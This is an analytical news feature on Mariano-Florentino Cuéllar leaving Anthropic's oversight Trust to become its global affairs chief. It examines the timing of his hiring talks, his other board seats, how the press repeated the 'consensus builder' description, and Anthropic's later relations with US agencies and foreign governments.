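That missing date matters more for the Trust than for Stanford. Anthropic doesn't let trustees own its shares, so that they can judge its conduct without considering their own finances. A trustee discussing a well-paid job with the company has a financial interest in staying on good terms with its leaders, even without owning stock. Daniela Amodei welcomed Cuéllar to the Trust in January and became his boss in August.

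If the talks began in the last days of July, they can hardly have affected his work as a trustee. But if they began in June, they overlapped with the export control dispute and Bernanke's selection, and he should have told the other trustees and kept out of their decisions. He may have done so. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything he did.

The move could also influence later trustees, who now know that the company may hire one of them for a senior post. Most will not want such a job, and Bernanke has little need of one. But a trustee who hopes for an offer has a reason to be agreeable, and if that trustee holds back advice, the public suffers without learning of it.

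Many governments deal with the same problem by making officials wait before they work for companies they regulated. Cuéllar went directly from trustee to executive. Anthropic did not mention any waiting period in the Trust's agreement, which is not public.

Anthropic replied that Cuéllar had stepped down to take the job and that the Trust "will select a successor under its normal process." His resignation solves the most serious problem, because he no longer has a vote on who sits on the board that supervises his managers. It also did not change the Trust's powers. The company gained an executive who had spent six months thinking about its duty to the public, and that experience may do more good inside the company than outside it.

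These are good answers about the period after 4 August, but they do not cover the weeks before. Anthropic could easily address that part of the concern by publishing when the talks began and whether Cuéllar took part in Trust business during them.

A successor had been promised, but the Trust did not appoint a new trustee until 21 October. It chose Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Kahn reported that Stubbs filled one of two open seats and that Cuéllar's was still vacant. The distinction is partly a formality, since all trustees have the same role. Stubbs's appointment brought the Trust back to four members, the number it had just before Cuéllar resigned, but one fewer than the five in Anthropic's description. He did not replace Cuéllar's knowledge of law and diplomacy, although Fontaine has long experience of foreign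 policy.

The trustees' independence became more important that autumn, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, because they would be the main people able to discipline the founders if shareholders could not. Anthropic's filing of 26 October gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on certain matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. Critics complained that public shareholders would have little say over strategy. Anthropic wants this because it believes that investors might push it to neglect safety.

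### The seats he held elsewhere

Cuéllar had several other outside roles when he joined Anthropic, and the evidence on which ones he kept is uneven. The main source is his Stanford Law School profile, which was still online in October. It lists him as on leave but also as a trustee of Anthropic, a role he left in August, so it is weak evidence that he kept the other seats it mentions.

| Organization | Role | Did he keep it? | Possible conflict |
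|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Corporation | Member since 2019 | Yes, as of October 2026 | Harvard is an Anthropic customer |
| Hewlett Foundation | Chair of the board | Listed by Stanford, not confirmed | Grants for research on technology policy |
| LawZero | Board member | Listed by Stanford, not confirmed | Its research may be critical of Anthropic's approach |
| Inflection AI | Board member | Listed by Stanford, not confirmed | Competes with Anthropic |

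Cuéllar's Harvard seat is the best documented. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) still described him as a member of the Corporation, the university's highest governing body, 11 weeks after he changed jobs. Harvard's largest faculty gives its members access to Claude, which Stubbs had helped to secure as its AI adviser. In September Harvard's president announced $150 million for research and infrastructure, partly for wider access to commercial AI models. An Anthropic executive therefore helps govern a university that is deciding how much to spend on products like Anthropic's. Universities routinely handle such conflicts by having the member leave the room, but the Crimson did not report whether Cuéllar does.

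The Inflection board seat would be the hardest to justify. Inflection develops its own AI models, and American antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director or officer of two large competitors. Whether the rule would apply here depends on how much the two companies' businesses overlap. By Stanford's account, he was on Inflection's board while he was also an Anthropic trustee, which is a separate problem because the Trust's rule against a financial stake in Anthropic doesn't cover a trustee's ties to a rival company.

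LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI, listed Cuéllar on its team page in March 2026, before Anthropic hired him. The conflict there would be milder because LawZero and Anthropic share many aims, but LawZero's credibility depends partly on its independence from the big developers. At Hewlett, a chair employed by Anthropic would need to sit out decisions on grants to groups that study or criticize AI companies.

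### What he had said about people in his position

In the April 2026 podcast on the AI summits, Nidhi Singh asked Cuéllar whether heads of state, technology executives or civil society activists were the hardest to get a straight answer from. He chose none of the three and named former officials who work for companies.

In his recorded conversation with Singh, Cuéllar explained this sympathetically. He said such people have long practice in explaining things to the public, but their employers need them to tell "a compelling story" about the company, which leaves them "betwixt and between". He did not accuse them of lying. It is difficult for a listener to tell which parts of an answer are the person's own opinion and which parts the company needs. He then moved on to the crowds in Delhi, and Singh did not pursue the point.

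His statement on joining the company in August is a fair test of the remark. Its closing sentence starts with a principle he had defended for years, including in his work with Huq: "Democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances." It then says there is "no more consequential place" to shape that work than Anthropic. The second claim does not follow from the first, since democracies set terms through legislatures, courts and agencies, and Cuéllar had worked in or advised all three. He may well believe both claims, but he argued only the first when no AI company was paying him.

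## Who called Cuéllar a consensus builder, and does the record support it?

On the day Cuéllar was appointed, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the company had chosen a consensus builder with wide experience of government and knowledge of AI. The Reuters reporter, Dastin, did not name the spokesperson or quote the remark directly, so the exact wording may be Dastin's.

As Dastin reported it, the remark did not mention the Trump administration. In the next sentence Dastin wrote, without attribution, that Cuéllar's task was to find common ground with a Republican administration that had blacklisted the company. Readers could easily run the two sentences together and conclude that somebody had judged Cuéllar suited to that task, but nobody quoted in the story said quite that.

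Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Cuéllar would be "finding common cause with heads of state and policy leaders", but did not use the phrase "consensus builder". Daniela Amodei praised his "pragmatism" and wrote that she could not think of anyone better prepared to work with governments. She had just become his boss, so her praise adds little evidence.

### How other outlets repeated the phrase

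Some outlets attributed the description to the spokesperson, while others dropped the attribution. The Colombian business newspaper La República ran the Reuters story in Spanish the same day as *Anthropic nombra director de asuntos globales para abordar política sobre IA* (2026). Even the article's short summary attributes "una persona capaz de generar consenso" (a person able to create consensus) to the spokesperson.

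A day later, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine Business Today, repeated the description without mentioning the spokesperson. It said Cuéllar "reportedly" had experience of government and AI policy, "making him seem like a consensus builder". The spokesperson had listed experience and consensus building as separate qualities, but the article treated the first as evidence of the second, though plenty of people with long careers in government are bad at reaching agreement.

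The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026) left out the phrase "consensus builder." The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, reported in its own words that Cuéllar had earned a reputation as a pragmatist on the court. That is a different quality, since a pragmatic judge can still end up in the minority. A photo caption in *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026), a late September profile on the San Francisco news site Mission Local, went further than Anthropic had, saying he was already on his way to being "AI's global diplomat" before the company existed.

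Anthropic did not invent this image of Cuéllar, since Stanford's alumni magazine had described him in similar terms more than a decade earlier.

### A conservative friend and a former chief justice

Two people outside Anthropic praised Cuéllar under their own names. One was Oren Cass, founder of American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports tariffs and government help for American industry. Cass told Dastin that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions and eager to find the root of any disagreement. Cass predicted that Cuéllar would take an approach "that provokes good deliberative policymaking with the administration".

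Cass called Cuéllar a friend. They met several years ago and started organizing lunches where people from both parties talked. Friends tend to judge each other generously, but the friendship is also evidence of Cuéllar's open-mindedness, because a conservative who found him closed-minded would hardly have organized lunches with him. The lunches are weaker evidence about his bargaining, since guests at a lunch do not have to sign anything or give anything up.

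Cass was also predicting how Cuéllar would behave, not how officials would react. Dastin identified Cass only as the founder of a think tank, so his opinion is not evidence of the administration's.

The other was Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who was chief justice for all of Cuéllar's time on the California Supreme Court. She wrote to the Daily Journal that he was "a problem solver and a peace maker who could put everyone at ease" and that he could "bring down the temperature in the room" on difficult cases. She also called him an inventive thinker who paid attention to detail and to getting things done.

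Her view carries more weight than Cass's on how Cuéllar works in a group. She attended the justices' private discussions and had chosen him to run the courts' interpreter program. She also had less reason than most colleagues to flatter him, because the two voted on opposite sides in the DNA, Yelp and tribal casino cases, and his casino opinion had mocked part of her argument.

Still, Cantil-Sakauye did not name a case in which Cuéllar had brought two sides together, and people rarely list a former colleague's faults when he starts a new job. Her description fits a judge who kept arguments friendly just as well as one who changed votes. Cuéllar's dissents suggest that he was sometimes friendly without being persuasive.

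That week's stories in Reuters, The Next Web, Business Today and the Daily Journal quote no critic of the appointment and nobody in the administration. None mentions asking the White House, the Commerce Department or the Pentagon for comment.

This silence is weak evidence of what officials thought of Cuéllar. They had been willing to attack Anthropic's leaders by name, as Hegseth had done to Dario Amodei in April, so they may not have minded Cuéllar, but they may equally have paid no attention to his appointment. Because they said nothing, the public judgments of him in August came from his employer, a friend and a former colleague. Their judgments are useful because they know him, but none of them was in a position to know how Trump's officials would receive him.

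### Getting a group to agree

"Consensus builder" can mean that Cuéllar gets groups to agree, that he works well with conservatives, or that he can reach agreements with this administration. There is good evidence for the first and much less for the other two.

He co-chaired the education commission that reported unanimously in 2013 and the nuclear task force, and he got dozens of independent courts to carry out one plan for interpreters. The subjects and the kinds of people involved were different each time, so it is unlikely that he was just lucky in his colleagues.

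The 2010 sentencing law is weaker evidence because the senators made the decisive bargain themselves. His record on the court is mixed, since it includes both the unanimous bail ruling and the DNA dissent.

He was best at building consensus when he chaired a group that was writing advice. People agree more easily on advice than on a decision, and a chair can leave out a question that would split the group, as the nuclear task force did with the question of allies that build a bomb anyway.

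The dispute with the Pentagon can't be resolved that way. A contract that didn't say whether the Pentagon could use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons would only postpone the argument until an officer wanted to use it for one of them.

Cuéllar's position has also changed, because at Anthropic he speaks for one side. People trust a chair partly because he does not work for any of the parties. Some of his methods could still help, such as getting people to agree on what they are trying to protect before they discuss terms. But officials who would have accepted his summary of a disagreement when he ran Carnegie now have reason to check whether it favors the company.

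### Working with conservatives

Cuéllar has worked productively with conservatives for years on the council of the Administrative Conference, on the court and on the nuclear task force. Cass comes from a newer part of the right and is closer to Trump on trade than most of those earlier colleagues.

But Cuéllar has served only Democratic presidents. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that he had worked in the White House and federal agencies "in three presidential administrations", which were those of Clinton, Obama and Biden. In 2005 he publicly opposed George W. Bush's choice of attorney general.

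A Democrat can work well with Republicans, and Dastin, summarizing Cass's view, describes Cuéllar as both "pragmatic and progressive". But his party record matters more for first impressions, because a Republican official who has never met him will probably see his work for Obama and Biden first and may never learn about the lunches.

Most of his conservative partners also had little at stake in any disagreement with him, because administrative procedure and nuclear proliferation rarely divide people by party. AI policy in 2026 was harder because it involved the powers of the military and a president who had publicly attacked Anthropic. There is no public evidence that Cuéllar had ever negotiated with the officials now in power under such conditions.

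Anthropic already had respected Republican advisers. On 27 August 2025 it announced an advisory council on national security with 11 members, all former senators or senior officials. Anthropic (2025) described the council as bipartisan, and its members included Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri. Exactly six months later, Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products. The council may have helped in ways that aren't public, but it did not prevent the worst of the dispute. Cuéllar's friendships on the right could have the same limits.

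### Would Trump's officials respond to him?

SB 53 is the most specific reason to doubt that description. An official who wants to dismiss Cuéllar can describe him as someone who helped bring about the kind of state law that Trump's December 2025 executive order targets.

That objection would hurt Anthropic less than it seems to, because the company publicly supported SB 53 and any executive it sent to Washington would have to defend that position. Cuéllar may even be well placed to do so, since he can explain why the working group wanted disclosure first, though he cannot present himself as new to the debate.

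In Cuéllar's favor, he has criticized the administration in terms it might accept, as in the foreword he signed to the nuclear report. There is no evidence that the foreword changed any official's mind.

His temperament may matter more than his politics. According to Axios' *Lutnick*, personality differences worsened the clash that led to the June export controls. If so, Anthropic had good reason to want someone who calms disputes. But the same article credits another person at the company with repairing the relationship.

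### Washington after 4 August

Relations had started to improve well before Cuéllar's appointment. Dario Amodei visited the White House in April, and the export controls ended in June. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, had already brought Anthropic's products back into its programs. GSA said it did this because of the court injunction of 26 March, so the change doesn't prove goodwill, but it let agencies buy Claude again months before Cuéllar took charge of government relations.

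Several further events followed between September and late October. No public account shows Cuéllar taking part in any of them.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Who publicly represented Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary says the administration trusts Anthropic | 1 September, published the next day | Tom Brown, a co-founder |
| Briefing of the UN Security Council | Planned for 23 September | Dario Amodei |
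| Pledges to the Genesis Mission, a federal science program | 8 October | Nobody named |
| Memorandum with Singapore | By 14 October | Ben Mann, a co-founder |
| New price agreement with GSA | 27 October | Nobody named |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department had imposed the June controls, made the warmest comments. When Axios asked whether he trusted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Lutnick first answered about the company, saying "We trust Anthropic." He added that it had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side", and ended with a yes.

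Axios credited Brown, who had held several conversations with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 2 September, Lutnick introduced Brown to ministers from the G20 group of large economies in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Brown told them that he loved a recent post by Trump praising data centers, and spoke of Anthropic's support for a White House pledge on electricity customers.

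Cuéllar had been in the job for four weeks by then. He could have advised Brown, but the security commitments that ended the export controls came in June, when he was still a trustee. Lutnick also described a company that had met the government's demands, which has little to do with consensus. If that earns the administration's trust, Cuéllar's most important work may be inside Anthropic, where he can help decide which demands the company should accept.

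Lutnick's statement also came five days after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. Cuéllar, the new chief global affairs officer, had no visible role in that victory, which came from a judge's decision rather than an agreement between the parties.

### Money for science and discounts for agencies

The White House announced on 8 October that 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that aims to speed up scientific research with AI. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Anthropic said it had committed $150 million over three years.

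The pledge shows that the White House was content to be seen with Anthropic again. It is poor evidence of Cuéllar's influence, because ten other companies made pledges at the same time and Anthropic's partnership with the department predated his appointment. Anthropic had already announced a multi-year plan covering energy, biology and scientific productivity that might affect all 17 national laboratories.

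The GSA agreement has a similar history. In August 2025, GSA announced that all three branches of the federal government could have Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). After a one-month extension, that offer was due to end in October 2026, so the two sides had to agree on new terms or let it lapse.

Under the new terms, agencies get 40 percent off Claude and pay for what they use, with no minimum purchase. State, local and tribal governments get the discount too. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates the savings to government at $1 billion. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) explained that paying by use can make it hard for agencies to predict their bills.

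OpenAI had reached its own deal a month earlier. According to GSA, that agreement was for 27 months and included a 50 percent discount on ChatGPT. Anthropic thus got a standard arrangement after a competitor had, and it offered a smaller discount. The terms don't suggest that reaching the deal took unusual diplomatic skill.

Demand from agencies explains the agreement better. By Anthropic's figures, about 500 federal, state and local bodies used Claude, and use across civilian federal agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. Weekly users of its government version had risen about eightfold since February, when Trump told agencies to stop using it. Officials wanted the product, so a sales team could do much of the remaining work of reaching an agreement. Anthropic refers interested agencies to its public sector team, and it had hired Teresa Carlson in August to lead that work.

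### The quarrel that remained

The Pentagon took no part in this. Lin's August ruling covered only one of the Pentagon's two designations, and Anthropic was still contesting the other in the appeals court in Washington. On 27 October Wilkinson reported that the legal fight was continuing, while the company's relations with officials elsewhere in the government appeared solid.

Some Claude models have security clearance for certain unclassified Defense Department work through Amazon's government cloud service. The clearance means the system meets technical standards. It does not cancel the designation or require the Pentagon to buy anything.

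Success by Cuéllar would be easiest to recognize at the Pentagon. Civilian agencies already wanted Claude, and the Commerce Department had already resolved its differences with Anthropic. The Pentagon had not, and a new representative might help there. If he has tried, the talks are secret, as settlement talks usually are, so the lack of news is weak evidence that he failed. Wilkinson's report also came less than three months after his appointment.

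### Singapore, the United Nations and Brussels

Cuéllar's job title is global, but other people also represented Anthropic abroad that autumn. Dario Amodei was due to brief the UN Security Council by video on 23 September, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI*). The Council naturally prefers to hear from a chief executive, so the choice of Amodei is weak evidence of Cuéllar's standing in the company.

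In October Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the Singaporean government. Ben Mann signed for the company, and Kai Fong Chng, the senior civil servant at the digital ministry, signed for Singapore. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that the two sides plan to exchange technical knowledge on testing models, setting testing standards and responding to incidents. Neither side announced any spending.

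The subject suits Cuéllar, who had called in April for similar exchanges between countries, and someone probably asked for his advice. But Anthropic had also moved its former general counsel, Jeffrey Bleich, into a role that Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* describes as coordinating with international governments. Either man could have done the preparation, as could staff who were there before both of them.

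Singapore was also a willing partner. More than 1,500 engineers at its government technology agency already used Anthropic's coding tool, and the memorandum covers cooperation on matters both sides had chosen. Europe is a harder case. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and ask for access to the most advanced models. Constantin reported that the office had struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos.

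The rules for publishing outsiders' tests of AI models were also unsettled, and Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly sought some control over what reviewers do. In April Cuéllar had complained that companies' promises left open whether outsiders would take part in tests and how much the companies would publish. Anthropic, where he now works, can decide both for its own models.
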